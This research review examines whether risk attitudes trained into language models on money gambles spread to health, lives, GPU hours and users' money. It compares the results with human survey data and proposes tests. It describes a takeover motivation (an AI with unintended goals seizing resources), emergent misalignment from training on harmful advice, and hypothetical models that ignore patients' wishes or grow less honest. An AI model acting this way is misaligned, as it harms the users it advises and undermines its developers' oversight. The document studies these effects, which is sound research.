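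Human data can tell us how much bolder about health we would expect a person to be if all we knew was that she was 1.5 SDs bolder than average with money. In Rosman and colleagues' sample, the correlation between the two domains was 0.30. Suppose the reliabilities are 0.8 for money and 0.7 for health. The correction for attenuation raises the correlation to 0.30 / √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.40, which predicts that she would be 0.40 × 1.5 = 0.6 SDs bolder about health. The model in the example moved by 1.0. (Strictly, the 0.40 applies to SDs with the noise removed. In ordinary SDs the prediction is 0.30 / 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.56, which is close enough.)

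The prediction is quite uncertain because the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.30 runs from 0.17 to 0.42, which puts the predicted change in health between about 0.34 and 0.84 SDs. The model's ratio exceeds the human slope of 0.40 by 0.27, with an interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.49. On these figures, risk-taking spread further in the model than expected from the human correlation, but possibly by very little.

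The conclusion also depends on the assumed reliabilities. With Rosman and colleagues' alphas, the human slope is 0.44, and the interval for the difference just includes zero. The example takes its SDs from one sample and its correlation from another, but a real study should take both from the same people. One possible source is the data from 1,507 adults who took 39 measures of risk preference, which Meyer and colleagues note are public.

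Testing all four untrained domains gives a fuller comparison, but the human pattern differs little across them. Before any correction, a model that moved by 1.5 SDs on money would match US adults if it moved by about 0.6 SDs on ethics and recreation and 0.4 SDs on health and social risks. A model that had started rating everything slightly higher would look much the same. A good match with people is therefore weak evidence of human-like transfer unless the experimenter has ruled out a change in answering style.

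Even a precise human slope would be only a reference point, because it compares different people and doesn't estimate how training changes a model. The German panel's figure of 0.55 is for changes within people, but it doesn't estimate the effect of training either.

The human slope is also not a standard of correctness, because a model can be coherent whether or not its new attitude to money spreads to health. A hospital using a model trained on investment decisions would probably want that training to leave the model's medical advice unchanged. For that hospital, the best transfer ratio is zero, and a ratio of 0.40 would be a fault even if it matched people exactly.

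## What experiments have found about the spread of trained risk attitudes

Training a language model on money gambles usually changes its choices in other money gambles. How far the change spreads beyond money varies widely between experiments, partly because experimenters have tested very different things.

### Lotteries and DOSPERT

Wang and colleagues trained six models on lottery choices but gave DOSPERT to only one, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. They compared the original with three trained copies. One copy learned from the choices of a strongly risk-seeking agent (CRRA with θ = −5), and the other two from risk-averse agents (θ = 0.71 and θ = 1). Each training question offered two lotteries with average payouts between $100 and $1,000, and the answer was a single letter.

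On new lotteries, the risk-seeking copy matched its target agent's choices 94% of the time with two options and about 79% of the time with four, where guessing would score 25%. On DOSPERT, it gave the highest ratings for financial risk-taking. The copies differed less on the ethical, health, recreational and social items, so Wang and colleagues suggested that lottery training had mainly changed the model's preferences about financial risk.

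People's answers would show much the same pattern, with the largest difference in the financial domain. We would expect someone who rates DOSPERT's financial items one point above average to rate the other four domains only 0.2 to 0.5 points above average, given the correlations in Rosman and colleagues' sample and the standard deviations in Blais and Weber's. The effect of the model's training may therefore have spread about as much as the human correlations predict, or less. Wang and colleagues published the domain scores only as a chart, without the numbers, so we can't calculate a precise transfer ratio.

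The experiment also lacked most of the controls that would rule out other explanations. Wang and colleagues did not report a copy trained on random answers or repeated runs with different seeds, and DOSPERT has no reversed items. The model they tested had not been trained to follow instructions, so its stated likelihood of sunbathing without sunscreen may not mean much. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained to reason before answering gave very volatile answers to DOSPERT, which makes it risky to apply the result to today's leading models.

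Even within finance, the training carried over only partly. All six models took the Grable and Lytton scale, a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, before and after training. Learning to copy the risk-seeking agent raised their average score from 26.0 to 29.5, still below the 33 that counts as high. One question offers $1,000 for certain, a 5% chance of $100,000 and two options in between. An agent with θ = −5 would strongly prefer the 5% chance, and would presumably choose risky options on most of the other questions too. Telling the original models to play an aggressive investor, without any training, raised the average to 36.8.

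The cautious copies' scores changed less. With θ = 1, scores fell by 0.9 points on average, and with θ = 0.71 they fell in four models and rose slightly in two. This is unsurprising because θ = 0.71 is only mildly risk-averse and the original models were already fairly moderate.

### From $100 to astronomical sums

Zhang and colleagues studied how risk attitudes spread for a different reason. An AI system might develop goals its developers never intended and try to seize resources to pursue them. If it were sufficiently risk-averse about resources, it might prefer a modest but reliable payment for cooperating with people to a small chance of taking over. Developers could afford to train it only on small gambles, so its caution would have to carry over to far larger ones.

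They trained a model called Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, using the choices of a CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar. They then offered it gambles over astronomically large sums. The original model chose the safe option about 2% of the time. The trained versions chose it more often:

- about 70% after supervised fine-tuning
- about 70% after *tie training*, which is supervised fine-tuning with some questions where two or more options are equally good
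- 52% after direct preference optimisation
- 39% with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal calculations while it runs

The conference workshop version of the paper's abstract gives 65%, 67% and 46% for the first three methods, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models from three developers.

They describe this as partial generalisation across 98 orders of magnitude. It is transfer across stakes, though, because the test questions are still about money and still have the same format. The task may also be easier than it sounds. Here is one of the medium-stakes questions, which Dhoot and colleagues reproduce. The agent has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between two gambles:

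- a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and an 86% chance of winning $28,000
- a 22% chance of losing $70,000 and a 78% chance of winning $890,000

The CARA agent chooses the first gamble, even though it is worth about $14,000 on average and the second is worth about $679,000. The agent's utility curve is almost flat beyond a few hundred dollars, so $890,000 is barely better than $28,000, and its choice depends only on the chance of losing. A model could therefore get many of the large-stakes questions right by picking the option least likely to lose and ignoring the sizes of the prizes. That rule would fail on small gambles, where the CARA agent's choice also depends on how much it might win.

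### GPU hours, lives and other people's money

Zhang and colleagues also report that the models' caution spread partly to three other goods: GPU hours (time on the processors that run AI models), lives saved, and a user's money. Dhoot and colleagues repeated the lottery training on four newer models and published the rates for each good.

Dhoot and colleagues compared it with *character training*, in which one copy of the model has a description of a risk-averse character in its prompt, and a second copy, without the description, is trained to answer questions more like the first would. The questions were 960 everyday decisions from 16 areas of life, including personal finance, health, farming and sport. Because the questions cover so many areas, character training cannot show how narrow training spreads. It is still a useful comparison because they also trained control characters, including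 a risk-seeking one and the keeper of a small-town mineral museum, whose description mentions neither risk nor resources.

The table shows how often, in percent, the two Google Gemma models made the same choice as the CARA agent. The figures for lottery training come from tie training. The risk-averse character is the version whose description most closely matches the risk-seeking character's.

| Model and training | Its own money | GPU hours | Lives saved | A user's money |
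|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, original | 10 | 19 | 16 | 23 |
| Lotteries | 59 | 83 | 51 | 78 |
| Risk-averse character | 81 | 61 | 23 | 39 |
| Risk-seeking character | 4 | 14 | 9 | 19 |
| Museum keeper | 22 | 19 | 17 | 37 |
| Gemma-4-31B, original | 14 | 23 | 15 | 21 |
| Lotteries | 89 | 54 | 35 | 81 |
| Risk-averse character | 67 | 51 | 15 | 23 |
| Risk-seeking character | 3 | 18 | 22 | 41 |
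| Museum keeper | 19 | 26 | 16 | 22 |

Lottery training spread to all three goods in both models, though less to lives than to a user's money. The training answers included written calculations of the CARA agent's utility for each option. The models may have learned this calculation and applied it to the numbers in any question, whether they counted dollars or lives. Wang and colleagues trained on single-letter answers and tested with a questionnaire with almost nothing to calculate, which may be one reason they found less spread.

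The effect of character training spread to choices about GPU hours, but in the larger model it had almost no effect on choices about lives or a user's money. The result for users' money matches the instructions in the character description, which were to be cautious with the model's own resources and to follow users' risk preferences with theirs. The lottery-trained model had no such instructions and became cautious with everyone's money.

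A low score on lives may also be a good thing. If the curve that Dhoot and colleagues used for dollars applies to lives, saving 500 people has more than 99% of the value of saving a million. An agent with that curve would give up a very good chance of saving a million people for a slightly better chance of saving 500. Most people would probably be horrified by this, so a model that doesn't extend its financial caution to lives may have better judgement than one that does.

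Some of the smaller effects may not be transfer of risk attitudes, because a control character produced similar ones. In Gemma-4-12B, the risk-averse character raised the score on a user's money from 23% to 39%, and the museum keeper, a control, raised it to 37%. In Gemma-4-31B, the risk-seeking character raised the share of cautious choices with a user's money from 21% to 41%, which nobody has explained. The published rates imply about 150 scored questions for each of these goods, so differences below about ten percentage points could easily be chance, but all three of these increases are larger.

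Dhoot and colleagues had no equivalent control for lottery training, such as a model trained on lotteries with random answers. The effects of lottery training are much larger than those of the museum keeper, so they are unlikely to come entirely from the training process. Still, each figure comes from a single training run.

### Differences between models

The same training had very different effects on the two models from the Qwen family. In Qwen3.8-27B, neither supervised fine-tuning nor tie training noticeably changed choices about the model's own money, so there was no change that could transfer. Direct preference optimisation raised that model's score on its own money from 19% to 43%, and its scores on the other goods rose by 10 to 14 points. In both Gemma models, direct preference optimisation had almost no effect.

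Character training also seemed to have a much weaker effect on Qwen. The best description raised Gemma-4-31B's score on its own money from 14% to 91%, but Qwen3.8-27B's only from 19% to 39%. Dhoot and colleagues conclude that the character is harder to instil in Qwen models.

Their other tests suggest that the prompt's wording may be partly responsible. In the main test, the researchers told models to think briefly, not to explain their calculations and to return only the label of their choice. When they removed these instructions and changed the format of the questions, the trained Qwen3.8-27B matched the CARA agent 95% of the time, compared with 28% for the original model. Its typical answer to the budget questions in that set ran to more than 2,000 words or pieces of words. The model may have learned the agent's risk attitude but needed to write out calculations before it could apply it.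 The two tests used different questions, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Gemma-4-31B had the opposite problem. The character-trained model put nothing into the gamble in all 64 questions that asked it to divide a budget, usually answering in one or two words. The CARA agent would typically have put in about 13%. In another 64 questions where the CARA agent would take the gamble, the original model always took it and the trained model always refused. In these formats, training had produced a blanket refusal to gamble, although the model's character description said that it should never give up a plainly good bet to avoid a tiny chance of loss.

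### A side effect on patience

Dhoot and colleagues also tested whether the training changed traits it was not meant to affect. The largest consistent change was a stronger preference for immediate rewards. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 questions on which each model chose the immediate reward. The second column is the average for 12 versions of the risk-averse character.

| Model | Original | Risk-averse characters | Museum keeper | Risk-seeking character |
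|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55 | 68 | 63 | 57 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33 | 72 | 53 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25 | 43 | 28 | 4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7 | 26 | 6 | 3 |

In the Qwen models, about half of the increase also appeared in the museum keeper version, so that half probably came from the training process. In the Gemma models, the museum keeper version hardly differed from the original, so the risk-averse description is the more likely cause of the increase.

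This change could follow from the trained utility curve. Suppose an agent with that curve can have $500 now or $1,000 next year. For that agent, $500 provides more than 99% of the utility of $1,000. Even slight impatience, or slight doubt that the later payment will arrive, would make the $500 the better choice. A developer might still dislike this side effect, since a model that prefers quick rewards could plan worse.

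Dhoot and colleagues found only modest changes in power-seeking and little change in wealth-seeking, but some of the test results were odd. The museum keeper scored about 93% on wealth-seeking in all four models, while the risk-seeking character, whose description includes the idea that there is no such thing as enough, scored between 27% and 53%. The scoring may be reversed, or the questions may measure something else, so the small changes on these tests are weak evidence that caution about money does not affect a model's other ambitions.

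### How trained models describe themselves

Training on choices can also change how a model describes itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky economic decisions and then asked them to describe their behaviour. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the models could describe their predisposition when choosing between two lotteries as "risk-seeking", even though they had been trained on choices, not descriptions.

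Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that would produce this effect. They trained Gemma-2-9B on risky economic choices by adjusting a very small set of added parameters in one layer. They then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety, and how risk-seeking it was on a scale from 0 to 100. The trained model described its behaviour correctly every time. Adding a single fixed pattern to the original model's internal calculations had the same effect.

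Some of these questions are about risk in general, so the training spread a little beyond lotteries, but none are about health, sport or social life. A model that rates itself 90% risk-seeking after lottery training might still advise a patient against knee surgery. The result also doesn't show that one risk attitude governs all of a model's choices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* describes another experiment, by Plunkett and others, in which models learned to give randomly chosen weights to the features of options and could then report those weights quite accurately. Models can therefore describe quite specific habits as well as general dispositions.

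Dhoot and colleagues' lottery-trained models gave much less consistent self-descriptions. The models answered yes or no to statements such as a preference for government bonds over stocks even if the bonds returned less. Before training, Gemma-4-31B gave the risk-averse answer to 51% of one set of statements, the risk-neutral answer to 51% of a second set, and the risk-seeking answer to 51% of a third. The researchers counted "no" as the matching answer for half of the statements in each set, so a model that always answered "no" would score 50%. Gemma was probably giving the same answer to nearly all of the statements before training.

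Tie training made Gemma-4-31B's choices about its own money far more cautious, but its rate of risk-averse answers when describing itself rose only to 53%. In Gemma-4-12B, supervised lottery training raised risk-averse answers from 51% to 67%, but raised risk-neutral answers even more, from 53% to 74%. Character training changed self-descriptions much more, raising Gemma-4-31B's risk-averse answers to 97% on average. This larger change is less surprising because the description used in training begins by saying that the character is risk-averse.

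Several differences could explain why Bozoukov and colleagues found such a clear effect on self-description and Dhoot and colleagues didn't. The first group trained for boldness and the second for caution, and they used different models and asked different questions. Training on worked calculations may also change a model's self-description less than training on bare choices does, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

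Kocielnik and colleagues found that questionnaire answers and play in games can change separately, so even a clear change in how a model describes itself is weak evidence of how it will behave.

### Spread in the other direction

Training unrelated to gambles can change a model's financial choices. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made models more risk-averse in economic tasks. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. The models remained cautious when prompted not to be, and their caution affected their economic forecasts.

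People who rate themselves as less likely to take ethical risks also tend to rate themselves as less likely to take financial ones, with a correlation of 0.41 among Rosman and colleagues' US adults. We can't compare this correlation between self-ratings with the figure for models, which relates percentage changes in two model scores. A model trained to avoid harm might also become cautious with money because it has learned that a bad investment could hurt the user. That would be a sensible connection between ethics and finance, and the model's attitude to uncertainty itself may not have changed.

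Ouyang and colleagues see a drawback in this caution, because an economy needs some people and firms to take worthwhile risks. For example, if millions of people take financial advice from models that safety training has made overly cautious, they may invest too little in new businesses. The finding also matters for transfer experiments on released models, which have usually already had safety training. Lottery training may have to overcome more of that caution in some domains than in others, so the same amount of training might not produce the same change in each domain.

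### Bad advice is a different kind of training

Some of the broadest spread comes from training on harmful examples. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on risky financial advice, reckless advice about extreme sports or bad medical advice, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions on unrelated subjects. This does not by itself show that a taste for risk spreads everywhere, because only two of the three sets of advice were about taking risks, and training on the third also led to harmful answers.

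Giving bad advice is different from having a bold risk attitude. An adviser might tell a customer to put the $10,000 she needs for next month's rent into one speculative stock, without mentioning that she could lose it. He is being careless or dishonest about her money, but he may still be cautious with his own.

A risk-seeking agent still wants good outcomes, so it would choose a treatment that worked better and had no extra side effects. Bad medical advice includes recommending the worse treatment, which no attitude to risk can justify. Some of it is too cautious, such as telling a healthy adult to refuse a vaccine because of an extremely rare side effect.

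Someone who used only DOSPERT could easily mistake a model that had learned to give harmful advice for one that had become generally bold. Such a model might score higher in several domains but still choose between lotteries exactly as before.

Bozoukov and colleagues found some evidence that models represent training on risky economic choices differently from training on insecure code. They trained copies of one model on each, then compared the directions in which the two kinds of training had changed its internal calculations. The *cosine similarity* between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. When they removed the insecure-code directions from the risky-choice ones, the model still described itself as risk-seeking at least 92% of the time. Patterns taken from the insecure-code training produced that self-description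 only about 10% of the time.

This suggests that a model can become more willing to take risks without becoming harmful, at least when the training consists of honest gambles. It leaves open whether the same is true of training on reckless financial advice, where each example combines a large risk with disregard for the person taking it. Such training could change both the model's risk attitude and its concern for users, and a single score for harmful answers would not distinguish the two changes.

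### Which results allow a human comparison

Many people have taken DOSPERT, so it can put a trained model and people on the same scale in five domains. Of these experiments, only Wang and colleagues' used it after training on choices. The experiments on newer models measured transfer with questions about GPU hours or lives saved, without human answers to the same questions. Converting their percentages into transfer ratios would require a human standard deviation for each good, which researchers could get fairly cheaply by giving the same questions to a few hundred people.

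| Experiment | Trained on | Tested on | Spread | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Lottery choices | DOSPERT's five domains | Mostly financial, less elsewhere | Possible, but needs the domain scores and better controls |
| Zhang and colleagues | Money gambles up to $100 | Far larger sums, GPU hours, lives, a user's money | Large across stakes, partial across goods | Not without human answers to the same questions |
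| Dhoot and colleagues, lottery training | The same small money gambles | The same goods, self-descriptions | Wide in Gemma, little or none in Qwen3.8-27B except with direct preference optimisation | Not without human answers to the same questions |
| Dhoot and colleagues, character training | A risk-averse character in 16 areas of life | The same goods, self-descriptions, patience | GPU hours and patience, less to lives and a user's money | No, because the training was not narrow |
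| Betley and colleagues; Bozoukov and colleagues | Risky economic choices | Self-descriptions | Clear, but no other domain tested | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty | Economic choices and forecasts | More financial caution | Only of the direction |
| Turner and colleagues | Bad or reckless advice | Unrelated questions | Broadly harmful answers | No, because the test measured harm and not risk attitude |

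## How to tell a coherent disposition from an overgeneralised one

Suppose a model trained on lotteries becomes bolder about money, health, recreation and everything else, and the experimenter has ruled out a change in answering style. The transfer ratio measures how far the boldness has spread, but it doesn't show whether the model now has one consistent attitude to risk or has carried a pattern from lotteries into decisions where it doesn't belong.

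### The case for each reading

If training changed the model's attitude to uncertainty itself, and not just how it values dollars, its risk-taking should change for every good it has preferences about. It would then be puzzling if the model became bold about money but stayed cautious about health.

A uniform attitude also has the practical advantage of making a model's behaviour easier to predict. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* points out that the more a model's risk-taking depends on context, the less a controlled test can predict about its behaviour in real use. Knowing that a person is bold with money only slightly improves a guess about the risks she takes with her health, whereas a few lottery questions could show how a uniformly bold model would advise patients. Some of people's differences between domains also come from noise, misjudged odds or the wording of a question rather than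 good judgement, and copying those would not improve a model.

The case for overgeneralisation starts with the training data, in which every example was a choice between sums of money and the answers came from a utility curve for dollars. Such data fit "be bold with money" and "be bold" equally well. A developer might have a good reason to want the first. In start-up investing, for example, one big success can pay for many failures, but a patient with one bad knee gets one operation and has to live with the result. It is coherent to have different attitudes to different goods, so coherence didn't require the boldness to spread beyond money.

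A model's disposition can be both coherent and overgeneralised, because a model could have consistent preferences that would be unacceptable in a hospital. An experimenter can test whether the model's new willingness to take risks still depends on the odds, the outcomes and the wishes of the person affected. If it does, the model has something like a risk attitude, but if the model takes the risk regardless of what the question contains, it has overgeneralised.

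### How narrow training could produce broad boldness

One possible mechanism is that the model infers a type of character from its training examples. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that later training refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the answer in it, and expect the assistant to become more like that character. This would explain, for example, why a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century.

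Someone who keeps choosing a long shot over a sure $100 might be a gambler, an entrepreneur or a daredevil. If training moves the assistant towards such characters, its risk-taking should spread across domains in roughly the same pattern as among the people in its training text. Going by the DOSPERT correlations, ethical and recreational risk-taking would rise more than social risk-taking. Traits unrelated to risk might change too, such as how confidently the assistant writes.

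The framing of the training examples should also matter. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which training on insecure code made models broadly harmful, but not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Writing insecure code on request isn't evidence of a malicious character. Similarly, training on lottery choices should generalise less if every question asks the model to choose as a risk-seeking investor would. The lottery experiments so far don't seem to have tried this.

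Several findings support the idea that characters matter:

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that training four models on harmful examples strengthened internal features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening individual features in well-behaved models produced harmful answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers looked for web documents connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.
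- Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models under 15 different standing instructions, for example to mention goblins in their answers. Habits spread more widely to other instructions when the training instruction evoked a character close to the model's usual one. Lottery training that specifies no special character should therefore tend to spread, although this experiment measured spread across instructions, not areas of life.
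- Dhoot and colleagues found that describing their cautious character with statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better in all four models than giving it procedures for particular situations.

Another possibility is that a general rule is easier to learn than a narrow one. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) summarise *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) as arguing this about harmful behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found it easier to make a model harmful in general than in one task only.

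The same could be true of boldness. "Choose the riskier option" is a simpler rule than "choose the riskier option if the outcomes are sums of money, and otherwise answer as before". Both rules give the same answer to every lottery question, so the training data doesn't favour the narrower one. If the simpler rule also requires a smaller change to the model's parameters, training will probably produce it first.

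If so, gentler training may not help much. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, then measured how often they did so in the trained domain and in others. For each pair of domains, the results fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the untrained domain) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained domain)

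Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.5. A model that gives unsafe answers 84% of the time in the trained domain would give them 31% of the time in the other domain. If weaker training lowered the first rate to 50%, the second would fall to 16%. Mukherjee and colleagues found that changing the length of training, its step size or the usual limits on parameter changes mostly moved models along the same line. These changes reduced the spread of unsafe answers to the other domain mainly by reducing how much the model learned in the trained one.

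A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Training only the last three gave a lower slope for unsafe advice than training only the first three (0.37 compared with 0.63 from medical to do-it-yourself advice), while flattery spread almost completely in both cases. If risk-taking resembles unsafe advice, its transfer ratio will depend partly on which layers the experimenter trained, which has nothing to do with whether the resulting attitude is coherent.

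Li and colleagues' own results are evidence against a complete change of character. They trained models on harmful examples and scored their answers to 822 varied prompts. Answers were less harmful when the prompt was less similar to the training data, as measured by the original model's internal calculations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. Rewriting the training data in another format, with the same content, weakened the effect by about half on average. Lottery training might therefore change answers to a health question with percentages and two options much more than answers to a letter from a patient. But a character can also show a trait more strongly in some situations than in others, so a weaker effect on less similar prompts doesn't rule out a partial change of character.

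The model might also learn a shallow habit of picking the option with the biggest number. The riskier lottery usually contains the largest prize, so this habit could answer most training questions correctly. In the games that Kocielnik and colleagues used, superficial cues, mainly about quantity, explained most of the instruction-based intervention's effect. But the intervention built from the model's own choices kept 74% of its effect without those cues, so models can represent more than a preference for large numbers.

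| Mechanism | Where boldness should spread | What should limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a character | Domains where people who are bold with money also tend to be bold, plus related traits | Training prompts that ask for risky choices |
| Learning a general rule because it is easier | Most risky choices, especially those that resemble the training questions | Cautious examples from other domains |
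| Picking the larger number | Any choice with numbers in it, even without risk | Questions where the safer option has the larger number |

### Tests that separate the two readings

A bold agent should still respond to the odds. An agent with the most risk-seeking curve in Wang and colleagues' lottery training would value an even chance of $100 at $89, a 10% chance at $68 and a 1% chance at $46. These valuations are extreme, but they fall as the odds get worse. To run the same test on health, an experimenter can offer the model a gamble between 12 more healthy years and none, and find the sure number of years it considers equally good. If the model has a risk attitude, that number should fall as the odds worsen, whatever the shape of its utility curve. The gamble should also become less attractive if losing means five fewer years instead of no extra ones. A model that has overgeneralised may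 take the gamble in every version.

Questions with an obviously inferior option are too easy a test of whether a disposition is coherent or overgeneralised. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models reject options that are worse in every respect, even though their preferences are inconsistent in other ways.

The next test is whether the model follows the stated wishes of the person it acts for. One patient writes that she would accept a stiff knee to avoid any chance of complications, while another with the same symptoms writes that he would risk a lot to play tennis again. A model with a sensible risk attitude might recommend surgery more often when patients say nothing about risk, but it should still give these two patients different advice. An overgeneralised model would recommend surgery to both. The original model should be tested the same way, because Fish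 and colleagues' released models did not adapt their advice to the writers' risk attitudes, though those models had to infer the attitudes from a few sentences.

An agent that ignores a patient's wishes can still be coherent, because it could have consistent preferences and impose them on everyone. But a model that gives advice would clearly be extending its boldness to decisions where it doesn't belong if it did this.

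A bolder model should also not become more willing to break rules. DOSPERT's item about keeping a found wallet mixes dishonesty with the risk of being caught, but an experimenter can separate the two by adding that nobody could ever find out. If a model becomes more willing to keep the wallet even in this version, something other than its boldness has changed, because the choice carries no risk. The experimenter can also test an honest act that is risky, such as reporting a manager's fraud when you could lose your job for it. A bolder model that still cares about honesty should become more willing to report the fraud, while one that has only become less scrupulous should not.

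This test has an exception. If an agent follows rules only because it might be punished, becoming more tolerant of risk will make it break more of them. That behaviour is coherent, but developers would still want to know about it.

Another test measures perceived risk, or how dangerous the model thinks an activity is. Lottery questions state the odds, so they contain no evidence that surgery or motorcycling is safer than the model thought. If training changed only the model's willingness to bear risk, its estimates of the danger should stay the same. The experimenter can check this by asking for quantities with known answers, such as the complication rate of an operation. If the true rate is 2% and the model's estimate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the model has become less accurate, and any extra risk-taking that results is a mistake.

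It is worth asking about perceived risk separately because a model's choices can fail to match its stated concern. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models of the time expressed great concern about every type of risk, but often showed less concern than people did about taking those risks.

The experimenter can also relabel the outcomes. Five years and 60 months are the same, so a choice between a sure five years and a 50% chance of 12 years should not depend on which unit the sure option uses. A model that picks the larger number will choose the gamble when the sure option is written as 5 years, but switch to the sure option when it is written as 60 months. Another version of this test describes the same treatment by its survival rate and then by its death rate.

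Released models don't always pass such tests. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models' preferences changed with the experimental prompt and that adding another option could alter how they compared the existing ones. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, rewording a scenario moved models' scores by 0.15 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale when the bad outcome was only a smaller quantity, such as less revenue, but by no more than 0.06 when the prompt stated a drastic consequence, such as a bridge closing. A lottery-trained model should therefore be judged by whether the training made it more sensitive to labels than it was before.

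Finally, the experimenter can train another copy of the model on the same lotteries plus a few dozen health questions with cautious answers. If boldness spread only because nothing in the data limited it, these examples should make the copy cautious about health but leave it bold with money. If both kinds of boldness depend on one underlying attitude, the health examples should also make it somewhat more cautious about money. This is the least conclusive of the tests, since a coherent agent could also learn to treat health as a separate case.

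Research on harmful training shows that differences in length can easily make such a test misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to undo the harm almost immediately, but traced most of this effect to differences in answer length. Studies also disagree on whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents harmful behaviour from spreading, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. The cautious health examples should therefore match the lottery questions in length and format, and a control copy of the model should receive health examples that don't involve risk.

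### Two models with the same transfer ratio

In each of two hypothetical models, A and B, risk-taking has risen by 1.5 human standard deviations for money and 0.9 for health, after correction for answering style. Both models therefore have a transfer ratio of 0.6.

| Test | Original | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure years as good as an even chance of 12 | 5.0 | 7.6 | More than 11 |
| Sure years as good as a 5% chance of 12 | 0.3 | 1.6 | More than 11 |
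| The even chance again, with the sure option in months | 5.0 years | 7.6 years | 1.0 year |
| Recommends surgery to a patient who wants to avoid risk | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| Recommends surgery to a patient who accepts risk | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| Keeps the wallet when nobody could find out | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| Estimate of a 2% complication rate | 2% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Risky choices about money, before and after adding cautious health examples | 30% | 90%, then 65% | 90%, then 88% |
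| Risky choices about health, before and after adding them | 35% | 75%, then 50% | 75%, then 35% |

Model A is clearly bolder than the original, but its answers are consistent with each other. A single CRRA curve with θ = −0.5 gives both 7.6 years for the even chance and 1.6 years for the 5% chance. The model treats years and months alike, adjusts its advice to each patient and hasn't become less honest. It also becomes less bold with money when it learns to be more cautious about health, as we would expect if one attitude governed both.

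Model B has overgeneralised. It chooses the option with the larger number, regardless of the odds or the units. It takes a gamble on 12 years over 11 sure years even when the chance of winning is one in 20. When the sure option is given in months, it prefers anything above 12 months to an even chance of 12 years. This habit explains the first three rows, but not the wallet or the lower estimate of complications, so the training has probably changed more than one thing.

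Comparing the two models with people would not have revealed the difference, because both ratios exceed the human slope of 0.40 by the same amount. A reader who saw only the DOSPERT scores would have no reason to prefer one model over the other.

A hospital might still reject model A, because it recommends surgery to willing patients more often than the original did. Model A might even be harder to correct than model B. A few dozen examples made model B cautious about health again and barely reduced its boldness with money, but the same examples weakened the financial boldness that model A's developer wanted. The examples did not repair model B's honesty or its estimates of risk, which would need separate tests.

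Real results will probably be mixed. A model might respond perfectly to the odds but ignore what patients want, and the verdict then depends on the model's job. Following the client's wishes matters most for an adviser, while responding properly to the odds and respecting rules matter more for an agent that manages a budget alone.

### Whether people are a suitable standard

Human risk-taking may be a poor standard for models, partly because it is full of mistakes. Many households, for example, seem to insure their homes more cautiously than their cars for no obvious reason. If a model can avoid such mistakes, it shouldn't be marked down for differing from people. The human pattern also has causes that don't apply to a model, such as age and sex. And some human-like transfer would be unwelcome. People who are bolder with money tend to report more ethical risk-taking, but developers wouldn't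 want training on lotteries to make a model less honest.

These are good reasons not to treat the human pattern as a target, but human data can still help predict how a model will behave. A model learns from text written mostly by people, and if Marks and colleagues are right, its assistant draws on the characters in that text. The correlations between people's risk-taking in different domains are then a reasonable first forecast of how boldness will spread after training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* distinguishes risk attitudes that a model might have of its own from those it adopts by imitating people or anticipating what its users want. Human data are a better guide to imitated attitudes than to any a model has of its own.

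Users' expectations are the other reason to compare models with people. Someone who asks for bold investment advice is used to advisers who might be careful about their own health, and to friends who skydive but keep their savings in the bank, so she would not expect her request to affect what the same model tells her about a lump in her breast. If it does, she may not notice, because the medical answer won't show that the model was trained to gamble.

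The argument from training text is weaker than the argument from users. It applies mainly if models infer characters, and much less if a model has learned an easier general rule or a habit of picking large numbers. Training text is also an unrepresentative sample of people. Novels and films probably contain a larger share of gamblers who are reckless about everything than Frey and colleagues found among American adults. In their sample, people who were bold about gambling and investing but careful with their health were about as common as people who were bold about everything. A model could therefore infer a more uniformly reckless character than the human correlations suggest.

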